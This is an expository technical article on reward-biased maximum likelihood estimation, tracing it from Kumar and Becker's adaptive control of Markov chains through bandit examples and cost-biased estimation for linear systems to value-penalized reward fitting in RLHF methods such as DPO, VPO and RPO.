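# Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation and its relation to value-penalized reward fitting in RLHF

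## Fitting a model by likelihood and acting on it

Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE) is a method for making good decisions in a partly unknown environment. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation selects the model under which the observed data are most probable. RBMLE adds a bonus for models in which a well-chosen course of action would earn more reward. Kumar and Becker introduced the method in 1982 in adaptive control, the engineering field concerned with controlling a system while still learning how it responds. Around 2020, researchers began to prove how fast the method learns. Starting in 2024, objectives of nearly the same form appeared in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Some of these objectives keep the bonus, while others turn it into a penalty.

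### Likelihood and a bet on a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and ten tosses give seven heads. If θ were 0.5, the probability of the exact sequence observed would be 1 in 1,024. If θ were 0.7, it would be about 1 in 450. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the data, here $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the value of θ that makes this largest. For a coin, the MLE is the observed share of heads, which here is 0.7.

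Likelihoods of long datasets are tiny numbers, so statisticians take the logarithm and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, which adds up over the data:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(\text{observation } i).$$

A smaller L means a better fit. For the ten tosses, L is 6.11 at θ = 0.7, 6.93 at θ = 0.5 and 7.65 at θ = 0.9. Because L is a sum over tosses, it grows with the data. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the difference in L between any two values of θ is ten times as large. This scaling matters a good deal when a formula combines L with another term.

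Now let a gambler choose, in every round, between a bet on this coin that pays 1 for heads and a sure payment of 0.6. A rule for choosing is a policy, written π. The value J(θ, π) is the average reward that π would earn if θ were the true model, so betting has value θ and declining has value 0.6. The optimal value is the most that any policy could earn under the model:

$$J^*(\theta) = \max_\pi J(\theta,\pi),$$

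which for the gambler is the larger of θ and 0.6. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two quantities for a much bigger problem, a Markov decision process. There θ is a whole table of probabilities for moving from one state to another under each action, and J is the long-run average reward. Note that J* belongs to the model and not to the world. A badly wrong model can have a very high J*.

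The obvious way to use an estimate is to act as if it were true, which is called certainty equivalence. With an estimate of 0.7, the gambler bets. If the first ten tosses had given only five heads, the gambler would have declined, and without further tosses the estimate could never have been corrected. Kumar and Becker set out to solve this problem.

### Learning while acting, and learning from a fixed dataset

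In the coin game the gambler's choices decide what data arrive. Researchers call this the online setting, and its usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. If θ° is the true model and $r_t$ the reward in round t, the expected regret after T rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\,J^*(\theta^\circ) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.7 and the gambler has stopped betting. Each round then adds 0.1 to the regret on average, so the regret after 1,000 rounds is 100. When regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the average regret per round stays the same, but when it grows more slowly than T, for example like √T, that average approaches zero.

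In the offline setting, the learner must produce one final policy $\hat\pi$ from data that someone else has already collected. The suboptimality gap, $J^*(\theta^\circ) - J(\theta^\circ,\hat\pi)$, measures how far this policy falls short of the optimum. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that if an online learner picks one of its T past policies at random, the expected gap of that policy is the regret divided by T. Regret of order √T therefore corresponds to an expected gap of order 1/√T.

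Learning from a fixed dataset has its own problem, which is coverage, or how well the data represent the choices the learner has to judge. Chen and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. One pays 1 on average and the other 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on every payout. The dataset holds N − 1 plays of the good machine and one play of the bad one. A learner who picks the machine with the higher average payout in the data loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large N becomes, because the one play of the bad machine may have been lucky.

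### Optimism and pessimism

Both traps come from treating a shaky estimate like a solid one, but the remedies point in opposite directions. Online, the standard remedy is optimism: where the data leave room for doubt, assume the higher value. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm does this for slot machines by adding a margin to each machine's average payout $\bar r(a)$ and playing the machine with the highest total,

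$$\bar r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(T^2/\delta)}{n(a)}},$$

where n(a) counts the plays of machine a so far and δ is a small allowed probability of error. Rarely played machines get wide margins, so the learner tries them. If the optimistic guess was right, the learner earns the reward. If it was wrong, the play produces the very data that bring the guess down. With A machines, expected regret under this rule grows no faster than about √(AT), apart from logarithmic factors.

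Offline learning lacks that self-correction because the dataset is fixed, so a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an overestimate. The remedy is pessimism, which resolves uncertainty in favor of the lower value. The lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm subtracts a margin, $\sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)/n(a)}$, from each machine's estimate and picks the machine with the highest result. In the two-machine example, with δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3.2 for the machine with one play and 0.1 for a machine with 1,000 plays, so one lucky payout no longer determines the choice. The guarantee depends on how often the *best* machine occurs in the data. If it makes up a share 1/C of the plays, then for a large enough dataset the gap is at most $4\sqrt{C\log(4A/\delta)/N}$ with probability at least 1 − δ. Poor coverage of the bad machines does no harm, because machines with few plays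 have a large margin subtracted from their estimates.

### Putting the value into the fit

Margins like these require an error bar for every option. For a few slot machines that is easy. For a neural network with billions of parameters it is extremely hard, as Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, stress. Reward-biased estimation takes another route and shifts the estimate itself. All the cases can be compared through one general form:

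$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \big\{\, L(\theta) - s\,\alpha\, J^*(\theta) \,\big\}.$$

Here L is the summed negative log-likelihood, α > 0 is the weight of the value term, and s is its sign. The criterion favors models with a high optimal value when s = +1 (optimism) and penalizes them when s = −1 (pessimism). The learner then follows the policy that is optimal for $\hat\theta$, so it still uses certainty equivalence, but with a different estimate.

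In the coin example, with seven heads in ten tosses and α = 5, the optimistic estimate is 0.78 instead of 0.70. The pessimistic estimate is 0.60, which makes the bet no better than the sure payment. It goes no lower because the optimal value is 0.6 for every θ below 0.6, so lowering θ further would not reduce the penalty. With 70 heads in 100 tosses and the same α, the two estimates are 0.71 and 0.69. The effect of a fixed α shrinks as data accumulate, so a designer has to decide whether α should grow with the data, and how fast.

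The more traditional way to build optimism or pessimism into model fitting is a confidence set, the set of all models that fit nearly as well as the MLE:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\theta : L(\theta) \le L(\hat\theta_{\text{MLE}}) + c\}.$$

An optimistic learner picks the model in this set with the highest J*. A pessimistic learner picks the policy whose worst value over the set is highest, $\arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{C}} J(\theta,\pi)$. For the ten tosses and c = 1, the set runs from about 0.48 to 0.87. Models inside the set are not penalized for fitting the data less well, while models even slightly outside it are excluded. The value term excludes no model and trades fit against value continuously.

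The two forms are closely related mathematically. Lagrangian duality turns a constraint into a penalty by adjusting the penalty's weight until the constraint just holds, but the right weight then depends on the data. In *Maximize to Explore* (MEX), Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) insist that their objective is *not* of this kind, since they fix the weight in advance and keep it fixed through every episode of learning. The coin example supports the distinction. At α = 5 the optimistic estimate gives up about 0.20 of log-likelihood after ten tosses, and only about 0.03 after a hundred, so no single c matches a fixed α. Mei and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for the pessimistic case, where their penalty is equivalent to a constraint whose width varies with α and with the policy under consideration. The penalty is easier to use because nobody has to compute the set or search inside it.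 However, α then has to account for the uncertainty that the error bars would have captured, and there is no confidence level to show when α is poorly chosen.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

In RLHF the policy is a language model that receives a prompt x and chooses a response y. Nobody observes a numerical reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples to get the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They sample two responses to the same prompt and have a person mark the better one. Then they fit a reward function r(x, y) to many such pairs and train the model to produce responses with high reward.

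The link between rewards and judgments is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other. The summed negative log-likelihood is

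$$L(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

so r now plays the part that θ played for the coin. (Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves L alone but moves the value, an ambiguity that any value term in RLHF has to settle first.)

Training against a learned reward also needs something to keep the language model near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons: the reward model is accurate only around the kind of responses it was fitted on, and without a restraint the language model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The restraint is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It enters the value directly:

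$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

This is the KL-regularized value, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Unlike most optimization problems in reinforcement learning, this one has an exact solution on paper. Define

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

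A little algebra then turns the value into

$$J(r,\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_r(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero when π = π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy, and the optimal value is $J^*(r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z_r(x)$. With two responses, equal reference probabilities, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability 0.73. The optimal value is 0.62, which is the expected reward of 0.73 minus a KL penalty of 0.11. An intermediate line of the derivation in Mei and colleagues omits the β in front of log Z, but their final formula is correct. Chen and colleagues include the β in that line.

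Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this solution backward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The term with Z is the awkward one, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

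$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m_i}\big), \qquad m_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi(y_i^-|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-|x_i)}.$$

The margin m_i measures how much more strongly the policy favors the preferred response in pair i than the reference policy does. The loss is L(r) with βm_i in place of the difference in rewards, since −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

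*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical point of view, sorts methods into two-stage pipelines, which fit a reward and then optimize it, and one-stage methods such as DPO. Both are certainty equivalence in the sense of the coin game. The two-stage pipeline fits r by likelihood and then acts on the fit as if it were true, restrained by the KL term. DPO does the same in one step, and its loss is the general form with α = 0. The KL term does not change this, because its coefficient β is the same whether a response's reward is estimated from thousands of comparisons or is a guess.

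### One notation for several papers

The papers use η to weight different terms. MEX maximizes the value minus η times a loss. In the version that fits a model of the environment by likelihood, that loss is L, so dividing by η and changing the sign gives L − (1/η)J*. Thus α = 1/η, and a larger η means a weaker value term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes regularized preference optimization (RPO), which instead multiplies the value by η and averages the loss over N preference pairs. Multiplying through by N gives α = ηN.

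| Method | Objective as written | s | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBMLE in Mete and colleagues | maximize αJ* − (L − L at the MLE) | +1 | α |
| MEX in Liu and colleagues | maximize J* − ηL | +1 | 1/η |
| VPO in Mei and colleagues | minimize L − sign · αJ* | +1 or −1 | α |
| RPO in Liu and colleagues | minimize ηJ* + L/N | −1 | ηN |

For Markov chains, Mete and colleagues also quote the 1982 criterion, which multiplies the likelihood by $f(J^*)^{\alpha}$, where f is any strictly increasing function. Taking logarithms gives L − α log f(J*), which reduces to the general form when f is the exponential function.

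In the theory of RPO, η shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This corresponds to an α that grows like √N when the loss is summed. Because L grows like N, the penalty still shrinks relative to L as data accumulate, but far more slowly than it would with a constant α.

The symbol β needs the most care because its meaning varies between papers. In DPO, VPO and RPO it is the weight on the KL penalty, and RPO's theory sets it to 1/√N, where N is the size of the dataset. In Mete and colleagues, β is only a technical constant in a regret bound, unrelated to any reference policy. Even where β has the same meaning, the evaluation may leave out the KL term. Mei and colleagues measure loss in KL-regularized value, while Liu and colleagues use the KL term in the RPO algorithm but evaluate the resulting policy by expected reward alone. A gap of 0.1 therefore measures a different quantity in each paper.

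## Kumar and Becker's reward-biased estimate for Markov chains

The gambler who stops betting also stops learning about the coin. Control engineers began working on this problem in the 1950s. Feldbaum described it in 1960 as "dual control", in which a control action both steers a system and produces the data from which the controller learns how the system responds. In the 1970s mathematicians began to analyze the problem in controlled Markov chains, which move between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the controller's action.

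For example, suppose a workshop machine is either running or broken each day, and it yields a reward of 1 for every day it runs. A running machine breaks down by the next day with probability 0.1. When it is broken, the manager can call the usual repair crew, who get it running by the next day with probability 0.4, or a new crew, whose success rate the manager does not know. If f is the breakdown probability and r the repair probability, the machine runs on a share r/(r + f) of all days in the long run, so the usual crew gives a long-run average reward of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

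Suppose the manager considers two models. The new crew succeeds with probability 0.3 under model A, which would give an average of 0.75, and with probability 0.9 under model B, which would give 0.9. If B is true but the early records happen to favor A, a manager who acts on the best-fitting model calls the usual crew at every breakdown. Everything that happens from then on is equally probable under both models, so the manager never learns that B is true.

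### When certainty equivalence works

Mandl showed in 1974 that certainty equivalence does succeed under an identifiability condition, which requires any two candidate models to differ in every state and under every action:

$$\theta\neq\theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,u)\neq P_{\theta'}(\cdot\,|\,x,u)\quad\text{for every state } x \text{ and action } u.$$

Each transition then gives some evidence about which model is true, whatever the controller does. The maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true model, and the average reward converges to the highest attainable value.

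The condition is very strict. Models A and B violate it because they agree about the usual crew. Mete and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that even a problem with two slot machines violates it, as does any other problem with a real conflict between exploring and exploiting. People usually know much more about the actions they take every day than about those they have never tried, so their candidate models are likely to agree on the familiar actions and disagree elsewhere.

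What happens without the condition is the subject of Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*. They took a finite set of models, attached a fixed policy to each, and let the controller follow the policy of whichever model currently had the highest likelihood. They proved that the estimate still converges, but possibly to a wrong model. Write $\bar\theta$ for the limit, $\bar\pi$ for its policy and θ° for the true model. All that Borkar and Varaiya could guarantee is

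$$P_{\bar\theta}(y\,|\,x,\bar\pi(x)) = P_{\theta^\circ}(y\,|\,x,\bar\pi(x))\quad\text{for all states } x,y.$$

The estimate gives the right transition probabilities for the actions that $\bar\pi$ takes but may be wrong about all the others. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification, because it identifies only how the system behaves under the controller in use.

Each time the controller takes an action for which the true model and a wrong model predict different transition probabilities, the true model's log-likelihood increases, on average, relative to the wrong model's. If the controller kept taking such actions, this gap would grow in proportion to time, and the wrong model could not remain the best fit. A wrong model can therefore remain the best fit only if its errors concern actions that the controller has stopped taking.

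### Why the limiting estimate never overvalues the system

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way out. It rests on an observation about the optimal value of the limiting estimate. Let each model's policy now be the one that is optimal for that model. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set the reasoning out as three comparisons:

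$$J^*(\bar\theta) = J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi) = J(\theta^\circ,\bar\pi) \le J^*(\theta^\circ).$$

1. $J^*(\bar\theta) = J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi)$, because $\bar\pi$ is by definition the best policy under $\bar\theta$.
2. $J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi) = J(\theta^\circ,\bar\pi)$, because the long-run average reward of a policy depends only on the transitions that occur while the controller follows it, and closed-loop identification makes those the same under both models.
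3. $J(\theta^\circ,\bar\pi) \le J^*(\theta^\circ)$, because no policy can do better in the real system than the best policy for the real system.

For the machine, with A as the limiting estimate and B as the truth, the relations are 0.8 = 0.8 = 0.8 ≤ 0.9. The middle equality also requires the Markov chain to be irreducible, meaning that the system can get from every state to every other. The controller then visits all states again and again, so the match holds in all of them, and the long-run average does not depend on the starting state.

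When maximum likelihood is combined with certainty equivalence, the estimate can stay too low in the long run but not too high. Suppose A is true and the estimate is B. The manager hires the new crew expecting the machine to run on 90% of days, but it runs on 75%, and the repair records soon rule B out. An overestimate leads the controller to take the action that exposes the error, whereas a manager who underestimates the new crew avoids it and gets no evidence to correct the mistake. Mete, Singh and Kumar, in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, regard this one-sidedness as a justification for optimism in general. They argue that any reasonable estimator should at least get the closed-loop behavior right, and that the inequality follows from that alone.

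However, the argument requires the controller to act on its estimates and observe the results, so the inequality does not justify optimism in the offline setting.

### The remedy

Since the ordinary estimate can err only toward low values, Kumar and Becker pushed it toward high ones. In the form that Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, and others use, the reward-biased estimate at time t is

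$$\hat\theta_t \in \arg\max_\theta\; f\big(J^*(\theta)\big)^{\alpha(t)} \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} P_\theta(x_{s+1}\,|\,x_s,u_s),$$

where $x_s$ and $u_s$ are the state and action at time s and f is strictly increasing and positive. Kumar and Becker themselves measured performance by average cost, so in their setting the bias favors models with a low optimal cost. The weight has to satisfy two conditions:

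$$\alpha(t)\to\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha(t)}{t}\to 0.$$

Both log t and √t qualify. (Some papers divide the log-likelihood by t, as Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, do. The weight must then go to zero while t times the weight goes to infinity, which is the same requirement in other units. A weight of √t on the summed scale becomes 1/√t on the averaged one.)

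For a finite set of models, a short argument shows what each condition does. Sort the wrong models by their optimal value.

Take a model θ with a *lower* optimal value than the truth. The controller prefers θ to the truth at time t only if the advantage of θ in likelihood is at least as large as its disadvantage in the bias term:

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(\text{data})}{P_{\theta^\circ}(\text{data})} \;\ge\; \alpha(t)\Big[\log f\big(J^*(\theta^\circ)\big)-\log f\big(J^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

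A wrong model can fit better than the true one for a while by luck. But by Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a given wrong model *ever* becomes K times as likely as the true one is at most 1/K, however the controller chooses its actions. The left side therefore stays bounded, while the right side grows without limit because α(t) does, so after some time the controller never picks θ again.

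A model with a higher optimal value than the true model cannot match the true model in closed loop, because the chain of three comparisons would then imply that its value is no higher than the true one. So evidence against such a model builds up while the controller acts on it. If the controller acted on it for a fixed share of the time, this evidence would grow in proportion to t, but the bonus in the model's favor grows only like α(t), which is negligible compared with t. The controller must therefore act on the model for a vanishing share of the time.

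Models with the same optimal value as the truth but the wrong closed-loop behavior disappear for the same reason. Write $\bar\theta$ now for a model that the controller still uses for a lasting share of the time. It must match the truth in closed loop and have an optimal value at least as high as the true one, which gives

$$J^*(\theta^\circ)\le J^*(\bar\theta)=J(\bar\theta,\bar\pi)=J(\theta^\circ,\bar\pi)\le J^*(\theta^\circ).$$

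The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. Hence $J(\theta^\circ,\bar\pi)=J^*(\theta^\circ)$, and $\bar\pi$ is optimal for the real system. The controller reaches this policy by doing what is best under its current estimate at every step, without ever taking an action to gain information.

### Two arms and two models

A problem with two slot machines, or arms, has a single state, so its quantities are easy to compute. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.6 under both models. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.3 under model A and 0.8 under model B, and B is the true model. The optimal value is 0.6 under A, where arm 1 is best, and 0.8 under B, where arm 2 is best.

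Suppose the learner starts with three trial pulls of arm 2, and one succeeds. The probability of that sequence is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 under model A and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 under model B. A is 4.6 times as likely, so a learner who follows the MLE switches to arm 1. The results from arm 1 multiply both likelihoods by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 4.6 and the learner never returns to arm 2. If B is true, the learner then loses an average of 0.2 per round. Under B, three trial pulls produce at most one success in about 10% of cases.

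Now add the bias with f(J) = J, the choice that Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, use in their account of the method. The likelihood of B gains a factor of (0.8/0.6)^α(t) relative to that of A. B becomes the preferred model once

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{\alpha(t)} > 4.6, \qquad\text{that is, once } \alpha(t) > \frac{\log 4.6}{\log(4/3)}\approx 5.3.$$

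With α(t) = log t this happens at about round 200, and with α(t) = √t at about round 28. The learner has no new evidence about arm 2 by then, and returns to it only because the weight on the value term has grown while the evidence against B has not changed. Each further pull of arm 2 provides new data, which moves the log-likelihood ratio toward B by 0.53 on average, so the learner will usually stay there.

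The choice of f affects the timing but not the outcome. With the exponential function, which gives the αJ* term of the general form, the log-likelihood gains 0.2α(t) instead of 0.29α(t). The learner then returns at about round 2,050 or round 58.

So far a faster-growing α looks better. To see its price, let A be the truth. Arm 1 is now the right choice, and every pull of arm 2 costs 0.3 on average. While the learner plays arm 1 the evidence stands still and α(t) grows, so B comes back into favor sooner or later and the learner tries arm 2 again. Each pull moves the log-likelihood ratio toward A by

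$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

on average. The bonus for B is α(t) log(4/3) ≈ 0.29α(t). After n pulls the evidence offsets the bonus when 0.58n ≈ 0.29α(t), which means that by time t the learner has made roughly n ≈ 0.49α(t) wasted pulls.

In the following table, the middle column shows the case where B is true and one of the three trial pulls succeeded. The right-hand column shows the case where A is true, using the rough figure 0.49α(t).

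| α(t) | Return to arm 2 if B is true | Wasted pulls in a million rounds if A is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5, constant | never | 2.5 |
| log log t | about round 10⁸⁷ | 1.3 |
| log t | about round 200 | 7 |
| √t | about round 28 | 490 |
| t/10 | about round 53 | 49,000 |

The constant weight violates the requirement that α(t) grow without bound. At α = 5 the bias multiplies the likelihood of B by only 4.2, which is less than A's likelihood advantage of 4.6, so the learner stays stuck on arm 1 permanently. A larger constant makes this less likely but still possible. At α = 10 the factor is 17.8, but three failures in a row on arm 2 make A 43 times as likely as B. If B is true and the learner starts on arm 2 with no earlier data, the probability of those three failures is 0.008. By Ville's inequality, the total chance of getting stuck is at most 1/17.8, or 5.6%. Every constant weight therefore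 leaves a positive probability of getting stuck, and only a growing weight removes it.

The weight α(t) = t/10 violates the requirement that α(t)/t go to zero. When A is true, the learner then pulls the wrong arm in about 5% of rounds, a share that does not shrink over time, and the average loss settles at about 0.015 per round. If α(t) were 3t, the evidence could never outweigh the bonus, and the learner would pull arm 2 in nearly every round even though that arm fails 70% of the time.

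### What converges

The case in which A is true also shows why the theorem needs an awkward qualification. The number of wasted pulls, 0.49α(t), grows without bound, so the learner returns to model B infinitely often. The sequence of estimates therefore has no ordinary limit, although the share of time spent on B goes to zero. Hung and colleagues restrict the result to "frequent" limit points, meaning those that the estimates approach along a set of times with positive density. Other papers use convergence in the Cesàro sense, which refers to averages over time. Hung and Hsieh write that the estimate and the policy simply have limits, which is too strong for this example.

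Accounts differ more substantially over what the estimate approaches. According to both the overview by Mete and colleagues and *Optimistic World Models*, it converges to the true model in the Cesàro sense. The 2020 paper by Mete and colleagues establishes only that the estimate matches the true model in closed loop and that the policy is optimal, and in general nothing stronger holds. For example, suppose B is replaced by a model C under which arm 2 pays with probability 0.5. Arm 1 is best under both A and C, and both have an optimal value of 0.6, so the bias does not distinguish between them. If A is true and the early data favor C, the learner will keep C as its estimate and play arm 1 forever, which is the optimal policy even though the estimate is wrong.

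I would not count that as a defect of the method, since no decision depends on the difference between A and C.

 It does mean, though, that a reward-biased estimate is a poor guide to actions that the controller has stopped taking.

### Larger sets of models

The method is also easy to run with a finite list of models. The engineer computes J* once for each model, and the controller then only updates the likelihoods and adds the bias. But the list has to contain the true model, which an engineer can rarely guarantee.

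Later the same year, *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains* (Kumar and Lin, 1982) removed the need for a finite list of models. Its controller needs no prior information about the transition probabilities except which transitions are impossible, which an engineer usually knows from building the model. The finite-set argument does not carry over directly, because when the probabilities can take any value, some model near the truth almost always fits the data better than the truth does, and the advantage of the best fit has no upper bound. But that advantage grows extremely slowly, like log log t for a single coin, so a weight such as log t still grows faster. The computation is also harder, because the controller must search over a continuum of models and solve a control problem to find J* for each one it considers. Mete, Singh and Kumar still list an efficient method for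 this search as an important open problem.

Borkar extended the result again in 1990, to chains with countably infinitely many states and compact sets of actions and parameters, so that actions and parameters can vary continuously within bounds. Other work from the 1980s and 1990s covers controlled diffusions, which move continuously in time, and linear systems with quadratic costs. Becker and Kumar had already found in 1981 that, for slot machines that pay either 0 or 1, the method reduces to computing one number per machine.

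### The alternative of forced exploration

A more direct solution to the closed-loop identification problem is to make the controller try other actions occasionally, whatever its estimate is. In the two-arm problem, the learner could pull arm 2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That is 20 pulls in a million rounds, and because the pulls never stop, the learner eventually finds out which model is true. The tests have to be frequent enough to identify the system but rare enough not to lower the average reward. Choosing α(t) involves much the same tradeoff.

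Agrawal (1991) built a controller of this kind for Markov chains. It takes randomized actions in some periods and computes the maximum likelihood estimate from only those periods' observations. Agrawal proved that the probability of a wrong estimate falls exponentially, and used the bound to decide how often to force exploration. Duncan, Pasik-Duncan and Stettner (1998) used a randomized form of certainty equivalence, in which the controller applies other controls with a small probability. They also covered diffusions and some partially observed systems, and their controllers are almost optimal in the long run.

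Unlike reward biasing, forced exploration tests every action on a schedule, including actions that are not best under any plausible model. If the only candidates are A and C, a learner using forced exploration keeps pulling arm 2 forever, even though that arm is not the better choice under either model. The reward-biased learner has no such reason to pull it, because no candidate has an optimal value above 0.6. According to Mete and colleagues, the 1982 method was the first to reach the optimal long-run average without forced exploration in the frequentist setting, where the true model is fixed but unknown rather than drawn from a known prior distribution.

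### An optimal average with no rate

Kumar and Becker proved that the average reward approaches the best attainable, but not how quickly. In terms of regret, they proved that Regret(T)/T goes to zero. Liu and colleagues call this a "gross measure" in their 2020 bandit paper, and the table shows why. The theorem covers a weight of log log t, which meets both conditions, yet with that weight the learner with one success in three trial pulls would wait about 10⁸⁷ rounds before trying arm 2 again. A weight of t/log t also meets both conditions, but with it the learner wastes some 36,000 pulls in the first million rounds when A is true.

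The multiplier in front of the logarithm can greatly change how long the learner avoids an arm after a failure. Suppose again that B is true, and that the learner starts with no data and pulls arm 2 first. With α(t) = log t, one failure sends the learner to arm 1 until about round 78. If the next pull of arm 2 also fails, the learner stays away until about round 6,100, and after a third failure until about round 470,000. With α(t) = 4 log t, the same three failures keep the learner away only until about rounds 3, 9 and 27. The 1982 conditions do not distinguish between these two weights, and the better multiplier depends on the gap between the two optimal values, which the learner does not know in advance.

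Kumar and Becker had little reason to seek a stronger guarantee, because control theorists of the time judged a controller by its long-run average performance. In 1985, Lai and Robbins introduced regret as a finer standard for multi-armed bandits and showed that the lowest achievable regret grows like log T over T plays. Their solution used upper confidence bounds, and most later work on exploration followed their approach.

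## Cost-biased estimation for linear systems

Kumar and Becker's chains have finitely many states, but the pitch of an aircraft or the position of a drone varies continuously. Near a steady operating point, engineers usually describe such a system with a linear equation:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_{t+1}.$$

The vector $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the control and $w_{t+1}$ is random noise. The matrix A determines how the state would evolve without control, and B determines how the control changes it. Each step incurs the cost $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the known matrices Q and R weight the state's deviation from zero and the control effort. The adaptive linear-quadratic (LQ) problem is to keep the long-run average cost low without knowing A and B. J* is now the lowest average cost that any controller could achieve under a model, so optimism means favoring a *low* J*. Control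 theorists call this method cost-biased estimation.

### One gain, many models

If the controller knew A and B, the best control would be $u_t = Kx_t$, with a fixed gain K. It comes from the matrix P that solves the Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(B^\top P B + R)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad K = -(B^\top P B + R)^{-1}B^\top P A.$$

When the noise has unit variance and is uncorrelated across coordinates, J* is the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries.

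In a one-dimensional system with A = B = 1 and Q = R = 1, the uncontrolled state is a random walk that tends to drift further from zero over time. The Riccati equation gives P = 1.62 and K = −0.62, so the best controller cancels 62% of the deviation at each step, at an average cost of 1.62.

Now suppose the controller estimates A and B by least squares, which means minimizing

$$V_t(A,B) = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\lVert x_{s+1} - A x_s - B u_s\rVert^2 .$$

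Under a fixed gain K, the system follows $x_{t+1} = (A+BK)x_t + w_{t+1}$, so every pair of matrices with the same A + BK has the same squared error. Suppose the estimate is A = 0.76 and B = 0.20. The optimal gain for that model is −0.30, and the model predicts that 70% of each deviation will remain at the next step. In the real system, 1 − 0.30 = 70% also remains. The average cost matches the model's prediction of 2.14, so the data remain consistent with the estimate even though the cost is 32% above the optimum.

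In the problem with two slot machines, the learner went wrong because it stopped playing one arm. Here the controller applies an input at every step, but the input is always the same multiple of the state, so the controller cannot use the data to separate the effect of B from that of A. The estimated optimal cost of 2.14 is higher than the true optimal cost of 1.62. This is Kumar and Becker's inequality with costs in place of rewards.

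### Adding the cost to least squares

The cost-biased estimate is

$$\hat\theta_t \in \arg\min_{\theta=(A,B)}\big\{V_t(\theta) + \alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta)\big\}.$$

With Gaussian noise of unit variance, $V_t$ equals twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant, so a weight of α here corresponds to α/2 in the general form.

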